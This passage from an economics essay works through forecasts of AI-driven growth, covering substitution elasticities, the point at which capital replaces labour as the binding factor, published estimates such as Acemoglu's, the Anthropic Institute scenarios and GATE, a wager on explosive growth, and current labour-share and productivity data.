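where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between goods. The eightfold gain that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated is one case, and their other results fill the rest of the third and fourth columns below. Their formula assumes that everyone displaced by machines moves into the remaining human jobs and does them equally well. The last column drops that assumption.

| Share that people must do | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1/3, and nobody changes jobs |
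|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 36,000 times | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 3,200 times | 3.2 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 128 times | 2 times |

Binder estimates that production could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in twenty, which corresponds to σ = 0. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it realistic that people would still do 5% to 10% of tasks and that σ would be 0.7, which would allow output to rise by three or four orders of magnitude. Their σ for human services is a judgement, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. Retraining matters as much, because the eightfold gain falls to twofold if displaced accountants do not become good nurses.

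The survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) bears on the size of f. In it, 43.9% of responses put the value of an AI service for mental health and emotional support at zero, the highest share in any domain. This is weak evidence of lasting demand for human therapists, because people who would pay nothing for an AI counsellor may not pay for a human one either, and more than half of responses gave the AI service some value.

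*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the preference for human-made work with real money. Some of its 1,025 participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and others bought the right to play them for a minute or so. In the first of three studies, games that an AI designed alone fetched 47 cents on average, and games designed by people fetched 37 cents. Across the studies, the AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more when buyers did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers had noticed the label, as they later recalled it correctly for 93% of the games.

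Choices between cheap games are weak evidence about services such as childcare or funerals, because players never meet the designer and even the human designers left the coding to AI. Anton Korinek expects people to keep preferring people in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the supervision of AI, where human contact or the performer's identity is part of what they buy. The game experiment does suggest that f shouldn't include everything now made by hand or with taste. An experiment in which parents chose between human and machine childcare, at prices that reflected the real difference in cost, would give much better evidence of the level at which GDP might stall.

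Such a ceiling would apply to GDP, not to physical production. Binder points out that robots can build factories and power stations just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

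## Building a forecast and judging published ones

A forecaster can build a projection from these growth laws and limits in five steps: identify the factor that limits output now, date the switch point, choose a growth law for the years before it and another for the years after, find the next limit, and convert the growth rates into output levels to check that the result makes sense.

### A forecast to 2040

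Labour limits output today. Most careful estimates of σ are below 1. In the task model, machines did about 81% of American tasks in 2023, below the switch point, which lay between 87% and 96%. Projecting that share forward at three speeds gives estimates of the year in which machines reach the switch point.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Switch point 87% (σ = 0.2) | Switch point 90% (σ = 0.3) | Switch point 96% (σ = 0.5) |
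|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, the American average for 1950–2023 | 2045 | 2060 | 2114 |
| 4.2%, the pace in the computer industry | 2032 | 2038 | 2059 |
| 10% from 2026, an illustration of a fast AI transition | 2029 | 2032 | 2040 |

Firms will add machines in the meantime, which raises the switch point and pushes the later dates back further. Anyone who forecasts a single year is assuming a particular σ and speed of automation, even if they don't state them.

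If the switch comes in 2030 and growth stays at 2% until then, growth afterwards is sA − δ. With 22% saving (s), 5% depreciation (δ) and machines that produce their own value in a year (A = 1), that is 17%. Taking output in 2026 as 1, four years at 2% and ten at 17% bring it to 5.2 in 2040. Growth of 2% throughout would bring it to 1.32. A hyperbola with an exponent of 1.5 that also starts at 2% would bring it to 1.35, with growth still only 2.3% a year in 2040. So choosing a hyperbola over an exponential raises the 2040 forecast by 2.5%, while the change of binding factor nearly quadruples it.

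The answer also depends on when the change comes and how cheap the machines are.

| Growth after the switch | Assumption about machines | Switch in 2030 | Switch in 2035 | Switch in 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | A = 1/3, today's ratio of output to capital | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| 12% | A = 1, with two years between paying for a machine and using it | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 17% | A = 1 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
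| 30% | A = 1.6 | 15 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

In the top row, full automation makes almost no difference because machines that expensive reproduce no faster than the economy already grows. The figures in the other rows are probably a little low because they leave out the one-off gain from automating the remaining tasks, which is 10% to 62% in the task model.

Sustaining 17% growth until 2040 also requires automation to continue. Ten years of such growth multiplies the stock of machines almost fivefold. If the economy passed the switch point with nine machines per worker, it would have about 43 by 2040, and the switch point would have risen from 90% to 98% of tasks. If automation stopped at 95% of tasks, labour would become the binding factor again around 2035 and growth would start to slow.

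Electricity is a likely next limit. Power supply takes four years to double in Binder's simulated boom. Output growing at 17% a year rises 1.9-fold in that time, so power could roughly keep up. At 30% a year, output rises 2.9-fold, and anyone who forecasts that rate for the first years after the switch needs to explain where the power will come from.

The last step is to look at the level of GDP a forecast implies. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so the 17% path leads to about $160 trillion in 2040, before inflation. Moll and Imas recommend starting with the level, by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Being twice as rich in 15 years would take growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth would also have to rise gradually. If it stayed at 2% for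 the first five years, doubling in 15 would take 6.1% a year over the other ten.

The exercise is useful because people use the same words for very different rates. Platypus Economics' *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* describes AI conferences where everyone agrees that AI will revolutionise the economy, but some technologists mean 10% annual growth for a decade, others mean 50%, and economists are thrilled by 3%. Over ten years, those rates multiply output by 2.6, 58 and 1.3 respectively. Moll and Imas also expect most people to name lower growth rates when asked about levels, but those answers are evidence about intuitions formed in an economy growing at 2%. The exercise can therefore expose a forecast made without working out the level it implies, but it can't show that the economy will keep growing as it has in the past.

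### Common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| One curve run across a change of binding factor | A single rate or exponent covers the whole period, although AI takes over most work partway through. The workforce often still comes from population projections |
| Fixed factor shares | Labour, or some industry, has the same weight in the last year as in the first, although one input has multiplied |
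| A past σ used after automation | The σ comes from data on older machines, but the scenario has machines doing nearly everything |
| A mathematical infinity read as a date | The forecast gives a year for the singularity but no growth rates for the years before it |

Holding industries' shares of output fixed causes little error in a forecast over a few years but a lot over several decades. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, contains a typical example. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so by the column's calculation doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. This assumes that their products stay as valuable as before. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them and everything else were 0.5, their prices would fall and total output would rise by 13%. For a hundredfold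 rise in productivity, the column's method gives a 21-fold rise in output, while the formula with σ at 0.5 gives a rise of about 50%.

So the arithmetic overstates AI's effect, even though the columnist uses it to argue that the effect will be small. The estimate is low because it assumes AI affects only three industries, which make up 20% of the economy. If AI doubled productivity in 60% of the economy, the gain at the same σ would be 47%. Anyone defending the column's conclusion therefore has to justify the 20% share.

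Using an old σ produces errors just as large. At σ = 0.5, ten times as much capital raises output by 43%, but past the switch point, the same increase in capital raises output ninefold in an economy that starts with nine machines per worker. Each figure is correct for its own economy, so a forecaster who assumes full automation cannot use the 43%.

The date at which a hyperbolic growth curve becomes infinite is sensitive to details that otherwise hardly matter. The curve in the worked example becomes infinite in 2126, but if growth had started at 3% instead of 2%, it would do so in 2093. A better test is to compare the growth rate the curve implies for the current year with the actual rate. The curve behind Roodman's median date of 2047 fails this test.

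### Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

Two economists' forecasts from 2024 differ tenfold although they come from the same formula. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs side by side:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of the cost

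The table adds three scenarios that the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm for economic and social questions, published in September 2026.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic, modest | Anthropic, substantial | Anthropic, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those automated or using AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
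| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

The Anthropic savings are in logarithms, so 0.80 means the cost of a task falls by 55%. Multiplying out Acemoglu's column gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is three times Acemoglu's, which accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two 2024 forecasts. Most of the rest comes from their different figures for the share of tasks worth automating.

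Both exposure figures describe AI as it was when they were estimated, but a ten-year forecast needs some view of what AI will be like in 2034. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Aghion and Bunel worked from estimates of what GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do with supporting software. Acemoglu thinks that most of the exposed tasks are either of low value or beyond what AI can yet do reliably. A view of future AI matters even more for the Wharton Budget Model's forecast, cited by Karger and colleagues, that AI will add 3.7% to American output by 2075. For that forecast to hold, AI would have to stay much as it is for half a century.

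The formula also has a ceiling. If AI could do every task at no cost, and automating all of them were profitable, then with labour's share at 57%, productivity would rise by 57% over the ten years, or 4.6% a year. No choice of inputs produces explosive growth, because the formula adds up cost savings on today's tasks and leaves out the machines and research that the savings would pay for. That simplification is fair while labour is the binding factor and AI's effects are small. But it means that Acemoglu's 0.66% is a forecast of what happens if the economy stays under its present growth law, not evidence about whether that law will change.

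### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put similar inputs into a fuller model. Tasks are complements (σ = 0.5), AI can do only the work of cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office jobs, and displaced workers have to search for other work. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI in the modest case and 8.3% higher in the substantial case. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher and growth reaches 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

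Much of the fall in labour's share happens because firms don't have time to build enough machines before 2030. In the long run they can always build more, so the return on capital falls back to normal and the gains go to wages. Before 2030, part of the gain goes to the owners of capital as a higher return. Labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 1.32 times as big as it would have been without AI, so total pay hardly changes while income from capital ends up about 80% higher. Pay also shifts between workers, with cognitive wages ending 11.5% below their path without AI and other wages 34% above it.

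This model limits the supply of capital but may still assume too much of it. GDP rises by 32% and TFP by 13.4%, so extra capital must account for most of the difference. Ordinary growth accounting puts the 2030 capital stock nearly 40% above its path without AI, and higher still after allowing for the unemployed. Because capital is worth about three years of output, this would take more than a year's GDP in additional investment within a few years. AI hardware earns more per dollar than buildings do, which would reduce the investment needed. But The Korea Times puts the whole AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, less than a tenth of a year's American GDP.

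Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions, but people have quoted them as if they were. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in October that American GDP could reach about $44 trillion by 2030. *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported this as a surge of nearly 50%. The $44 trillion figure can be reproduced by assuming that GDP grows from $30.8 trillion at 2% a year for four years and that AI raises the resulting level by 32%. The total rise is then 43%, of which about 8 points would happen without any AI. Growth averages about 9% a year over the four years, well below the scenario's 15%, because almost all of AI's effect comes after 2027.

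The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out robots. Research by AI adds well under 1% to labour productivity in every scenario, since physical tasks still limit research. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably a lower bound, and the model cannot produce the self-reinforcing growth of Davidson and colleagues' research network. The 15% growth therefore comes from fast, partial automation of office work. With σ at 0.5 and no robots, growth would have to fall once physical work became the limit, and extending the 15% into the 2030s would ignore that change.

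### GATE and its critics

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) connects investment in chips and AI research to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to be able to do 50% to 70% of them. The model's default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

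GATE's result comes from how quickly it assumes automation spreads, not from assuming that people are easy to replace, since its σ between tasks is about 0.6. With unlimited machines and σ at 0.6, raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to 30% increases the combined output of all tasks by about 90%. That is growth of 24% a year if it happens over three years, but less than 7% a year over ten. These shares count only what AI can do, so they are not comparable with the 81% of tasks that Jones and Tonetti found machines of all kinds doing. A forecaster who doubts that companies could reorganise a fifth of all work in three years therefore has reason to reject GATE's assumption about speed.

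The economists and podcasters Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin rejected it. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* they put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that the productivity of miners digging ore by hand and of cleaners in India would have to rise along with everyone else's. Both also objected that GATE assumes an S-shaped curve relating computing power to automation with little to support it, and that nobody knows where its starting figure of 10% comes from. GATE uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so trimming hedges can replace driving buses as easily as washing hair can replace cutting it. Fradkin conceded that macroeconomists routinely make this simplification.

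Potlogea and Ho added three factors that slow growth to the GATE model: AI developers who capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors unsure how much automation is possible, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and still explosive around full automation. They also report criticism that GATE understates growth because it has no general productivity growth and no fast loop of software improving itself. Omissions in both directions don't make GATE a moderate estimate, because their effects can differ greatly in size. GATE also leaves out robots and the time firms need to adopt AI, which are the constraints most likely to matter in the first years.

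The model's optimal investment level is a better test because it can be compared with actual spending. In GATE, the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output. Accounting for weaker research incentives and investor confidence lowers it only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between this and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little, though they acknowledge that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. But Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026), on work by the finance professor Jessica Wachter, warns that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify the $1 trillion that large technology companies are investing. If $1 trillion is already hard to justify, a model with an optimal level 25 times as high is probably wrong about payoffs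 or timing.

### What economists expect

Surveys leave any choice of model to the respondents. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies and AI policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year in 2030, somewhat above the official forecasts of about 2%.

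*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, reports economists' forecasts under three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can assist in any home or factory. Economists gave this a 14% chance. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 if it happened was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. Steady growth of 3.5% would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than steady growth of 2.5% would.

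Growth of 3.5% could be consistent with machines that can do most work, because the survey counted a capability as achieved only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people. If a machine costs as much as the worker it replaces, the number of machines grows slowly, and economic growth could be as low as the 2.3% in the worked example. The 3.5% figure would therefore make sense if machines became as cheap as workers by 2030 and then got no cheaper for twenty years. If their prices kept falling, growth should be higher.

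The economists' other answers fit this scenario badly. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists the medians as TFP growth of 2.5% in 2050 and 55% of adults in the labour force, down from 62.6%. That rate of TFP growth leaves one percentage point of the 3.5% output growth for labour and capital together. With a roughly constant workforce and capital earning 40% of income, the capital stock would grow by about 2.5% a year, more slowly than output. With capable robots, one would expect capital to grow faster than output. Medians of separate questions need not add up, and each respondent's answers may have been consistent, but the group's figures look like a boom in invention with very little automation.

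Karger and colleagues also looked at why the experts disagree. The economist Tom Cunningham, who has collected dozens of published forecasts, had argued that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. In the survey, beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) similarly observes that the two camps stay far apart even when paid to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about how much the world ever changes. A good estimate of σ between AI and labour might settle that disagreement, but better AI benchmarks will not. Expectations of sudden change remain rare. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a newer finding from the Forecasting Research Institute that about 80%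 of each group it asked expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026.

The best-known probabilities of explosive growth are older, and most of them assume that AI has already automated work widely. Davidson concluded in 2021 that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine counterarguments in 2023 and put the chance at roughly 50% by 2100, given AI that can broadly replace human labour. In a debate that year, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth after wide automation, and the economist Matt Clancy gave 10% to 20%. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* called both Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's useful as thought experiments but limited in method. A forecaster who uses the probabilities that assume automation has to multiply them by the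 chance that automation arrives by a given date. For example, a 14% chance of automation and a 50% chance of explosive growth after it give a 7% chance of both.

### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas accept that standard theory permits an explosion, and show that a textbook Solow model with harmless-looking numbers will produce one. They doubt that the conditions for it will hold in the next 10 to 15 years, and they list five that double-digit growth needs all at once:

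1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on what machines make, so that messy jobs, human contact and scarce materials do not become the limit.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

A long list of conditions makes any outcome look unlikely. If each of the five had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. But the conditions are not independent, and not all of them are necessary. The worked example reaches 17% growth with no improvement in technology, so the fifth condition is unnecessary if machines are cheap enough. Cyberattacks would have to do enormous, repeated damage to bring growth from 17% to below 10%. Without the technology and cyberattack conditions,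 the same calculation gives a 34% chance.

Their case is strong on the first two assumptions. Together these amount to an early switch point with no weak links left afterwards, and nothing in the evidence on robots, construction times or human services makes both likely before the late 2030s. The third matters less in the long run, since the owners of machines will have plenty of income to spend or invest, but it could easily interrupt a boom. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4% to 5% growth, which they insist is not a forecast, would make the economy 1.8 to 2.1 times its present size after 15 years. That is close to the fast end of the published forecasts that keep labour as the binding factor. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects 3% to 4% growth through 2031 if there is no recession.

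Moll has also bet money on it. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, the fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the highest quarter recorded up to a year earlier, so recovery from a slump doesn't count. Benzell had joked that the easiest route to 23% growth in 2027 was to destroy a lot of the economy in 2026. AI systems never count as people in the per-person figure. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and bets between other pairs brought the total to $60,000 against $240,000.

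At odds of four to one, the break-even probability is 20%. MacAskill should take the bet if he thinks the probability is above 20%, and Moll should if he thinks it is below, so both of their estimates may be far from 20%. MacAskill may need somewhat more than 20%, because a payment is worth less to someone who has just become much richer along with everybody else.

The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the most dramatic of the three, has total GDP growing by 15% in 2030. Population growth of a few tenths of a percent would put growth per person just under the bet's threshold, so MacAskill would lose even in this scenario unless growth rose further afterwards. With the worked example's 17% growth, he would win in 2031.

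*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sided with Moll but called the disagreement genuine and important. By November, according to EconoTimes, Moll's possible loss had grown to $80,000, against a possible gain of $20,000. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and Robin Hanson had joined Moll's. In Hanson's own model, growth jumps to 45% a year once machines can replace people, but a theory of what happens after that point does little to commit anyone to an early date for it.

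The outcome of the bet could depend on how output is measured. Statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. If factories doubled their output in a year but people spent only a tenth of their money on factory goods, and everything else stood still, GDP would rise by 10% and MacAskill would lose. Trammell argues that once robots can copy themselves, prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or the other way round. An earlier wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, guards against this by also counting energy use. Barnett wins if, by 2043, either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30%. Measuring energy use doesn't require a price index, but an economy that learned to do more with less power could grow explosively without meeting the energy condition.

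## Signs in current data

The bets and forecasts differ on when capital will replace labour as the binding factor. If the change had begun, it should be visible in several economic series. Capital's share of income would be climbing towards 87% to 96%, the share of tasks at the switch point, because at that point a worker earns only as much as a machine. Labour would then receive the remaining 4% to 13%. Output would be growing faster, and interest rates would be rising because investors could keep adding machines without driving down the return on each one.

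### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, published in a journal in 2021) turned similar reasoning into six tests on American data, most of it ending around 2014. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updated three of the tests and dropped the others.

| Sign of an approaching explosion | What Nordhaus found | Stanford's verdict, July 2026 |
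|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, with σ close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure regularly |
| Productivity growth rising | No. It peaked in the 1950s | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, by about half a point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No, the ratio was falling slowly | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
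| Information technology's share of the capital stock rising | Yes | Strong for software and research, mild for computing equipment |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | No sign of it in industries that use computers | Dropped for lack of regular data |

The fourth test is ambiguous because the ratio of capital to output could rise at first but should fall over time. Firms might accumulate machines before automation raises output much, but each machine would later produce more. Under the growth rule sA − δ, 17% growth requires capital worth one year of output, compared with about three years today.

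Nordhaus also estimated when the explosion would come, defining it as growth above 20% a year. In a simulated economy with σ at 1.25, growth reached that rate once capital's share of income passed 80%. At the pace of 2000 to 2015, the American share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. In newer data, capital's share, counted as everything businesses do not pay to workers, rose from about 36% in 2001 to 47% in mid-2026, or 0.45 points a year. That pace also leads to 80% around 2100.

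Extending a straight line is a poor way to forecast capital's share, though. In the task model with ten machines per worker, capital's share rises from 47% to 89% as the automated share of tasks goes from 75% to 90%. That increase in automation would take about nine years if machines took over 10% of the remaining human tasks each year and the number of machines stayed constant.

Stanford's tracker follows 12 series. By July 2026 it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong. Real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild in the previous month. The lab compares each series with a prediction based on its behaviour up to 2019, assuming its trend went flat in 2010. A series can therefore be rated as strong evidence just by continuing an old upward trend, as both of the strong ones did. Capital's share was already rising before generative AI existed,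 so its rating is weak evidence about AI.

### Three labour shares

People often mix up three common values for the labour share. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) puts employee pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes from production, in the third quarter of 2026. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for businesses outside farming fell from 53.7% to 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Growth models mostly use about 60%. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios start there, and Jones's simulations start with a capital share of 38.2%.

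Two adjustments explain most of the gap between 49.6% and 60%. Gross domestic income includes taxes such as tariffs and sales taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), a column by the economist Ray Perryman, cites an estimate that taxes take about 10 cents of each dollar. Removing them would raise 49.6% to 55%, or a little less, since some are taxes on corporate profits. Employee pay also leaves out what self-employed people earn by working, and including it adds a few more points.

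Whether a model forecasts hyperbolic growth can depend on how the forecaster measures capital's share of income. If returns to research are 0.6, automated research produces hyperbolic growth when capital's exponent in production exceeds 40%. Treating everything except employee pay as capital income puts the exponent at 50%, well above the threshold, but the measure with a 60% labour share puts it at 40%, exactly at the threshold.

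Several things besides automation can lower labour's share. If firms gain enough market power to charge 10% more than their costs, a labour share of 60% drops to 54.5% with no change in technology. Corporate profits did rise by $384 billion in the second quarter, to an annual rate of $4.7 trillion. Depreciation also counts as capital income, and computers wear out quickly, so an economy with more of them has a higher capital share even if owners are no richer. Perryman puts depreciation at nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income. After depreciation and taxes, the share going to profits, interest and rents rose from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6%, roughly half the rise in the headline figures.

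Housing affects measures of capital's share of income across the whole economy, because statisticians count the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves as capital income. Nordhaus noted that some analysts attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or to measurement error. Recessions also affect labour's share, which fell sharply after those of 2001 and 2007 to 2009.

Payroll data give a more direct view of machines replacing people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 American firms. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The declines were larger where people hand whole tasks to AI than where they work alongside it. But this age group makes up only 7.4% of the sample, and employment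 across all ages grew by 1.1% a year even in the most exposed occupations. A Danish study that the lab cites found the same pattern by age, but no link to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI.

### Productivity and investment

Output per hour in American business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output grew by 3.7% and hours by 0.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly rates vary widely. The rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 1.6% in the fourth quarter and 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.1%. Growth also averaged 2.1% both since late 2019 and since 1947, according to Quartz (2026).

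Revisions to productivity data are large compared with any likely AI effect so far. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision and a new quarter of data raised measured average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

The business cycle may also explain the recent rise in productivity. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares today with two earlier periods. In the late 1990s, output growth rose to about 5% a year, and productivity rose with it. After the financial crisis, productivity rose because firms cut workers faster than output fell. CSIS considers the present closer to 2009. Hours worked have been flat, which fits that view, but lower immigration would also hold them down.

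Federal Reserve economists also judge AI's effects on employment and productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve study, sorts industries by how exposed they are to AI. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed industries, but this is not new, and the gap has not widened. Software may be the exception. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half of American productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration since 2017, to making and using software, although that acceleration began too early for generative AI to have started it.

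Investment has changed much more. Soto and colleagues find that spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment added noticeably to US GDP growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026. In quarters when imports rose sharply, the increase offset much of that contribution, because GDP counts only what a country produces. A server bought from Taiwan counts towards investment and is then subtracted as an import.

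Subtracting imports is right for measuring GDP today, but it hides how much capital the country is accumulating, since an imported server does the same work as a domestic one. Construction spending also raises GDP whether or not the finished building ever produces much. The boom therefore shows that investors expect high returns on machines, but not yet that those returns will hold up as the number of machines grows. Wall Street forecasters expect the effect to fade, with US growth slowing from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

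Computers earn a small share of American income, and that share has fallen since about 2000. It would be rising fast if machines were taking over the economy through computing, although the statistics could miss part of a rise. Servers that a bank buys count as its capital, but if it rents the same computing from a cloud provider, Bontadini and colleagues explain, the payment counts as an ordinary purchase and the capital income appears in the software industry's accounts. Industries that use AI then look less dependent on capital than they are. The total for the whole economy is more reliable, but a few AI firms dominate it.

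### Why a steady labour share proves little

An economy could be some way into capital-driven growth with little change in labour's share of income. In the two-sector case, where machines build machines but making consumer goods still requires people, the share can stay steady indefinitely.

Labour's share of income gives little warning even when it must eventually fall. Suppose prices stay constant and a fully automated sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year and pays 60% of its income to workers.

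| Years from now | Labour share | Growth of total output that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 4% |
| 3 | 56% | 6% |
| 5 | 46% | 15% |
| 7 | 28% | 38% |

The labour share falls by less than two percentage points in total over the first two years, a drop that ordinary changes in profits could easily produce. By the time the fall is unmistakable, growth is already explosive or close to it. Earlier detection requires checking whether the automated sector really runs without people.

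### The labour in the AI supply chain

Nobody has properly measured the labour share of the AI supply chain. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that this share is the most uncertain quantity in the growth question, but that it is unusually easy to study because it concerns only the present. Researchers could measure it separately for each stage: application development, chip design, fabrication, the machines that make chips, data-centre construction and electricity generation.

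The calculation has to follow each payment back to its source:

labour content = own wages + sum of (spending on each supplier × that supplier's labour content)

Suppose an AI company pays 10 cents of each dollar of revenue to its own staff, 20 cents for electricity and 50 cents for computing hardware, and keeps the rest. If electricity has a labour content of 25% and hardware 40%, the company's labour content is 35 cents per dollar, made up of 10 cents from its own staff, 5 from electricity and 20 from hardware. This invented example shows how a company with few employees can still depend on many workers elsewhere.

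Labour content sets how fast machines can multiply. With a fixed number of workers, the stock of machines grows in the long run at the chain's productivity growth divided by labour's share in the chain, as it does with a fixed natural resource. If productivity grows by 2% a year, the stock grows at 5% a year when labour's share is 40%, at 20% when it is 10% and at 40% when it is 5%. When labour's share is zero, machines reproduce without workers and the stock grows at sA − δ.

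The Stanford lab already tracks something close to this. It estimates how much of each dollar in electronics manufacturing ends up as capital income across the whole supply chain, where 100% would mean a fully self-replicating loop. The figure is flat or falling slightly. The highest figure for any industry is also flat, and below its peak earlier this century. So there is no sign yet that the industries that make machines are becoming less dependent on human labour.

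The measure is imprecise because electronics includes phones and televisions as well as AI chips, and much of the AI chain lies abroad. Soto and colleagues note that two South Korean firms make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Profit margins are a bigger problem. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, including $4,000 in wages, and sells for $30,000, labour's share is 13% of the price but 40% of the cost. The high margin would make the chain look nearly automatic, although doubling production would take about as many extra workers as it would at a lower margin. An estimate should therefore use costs rather than prices, and check whether labour's share stays low as production expands.

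### What interest rates imply

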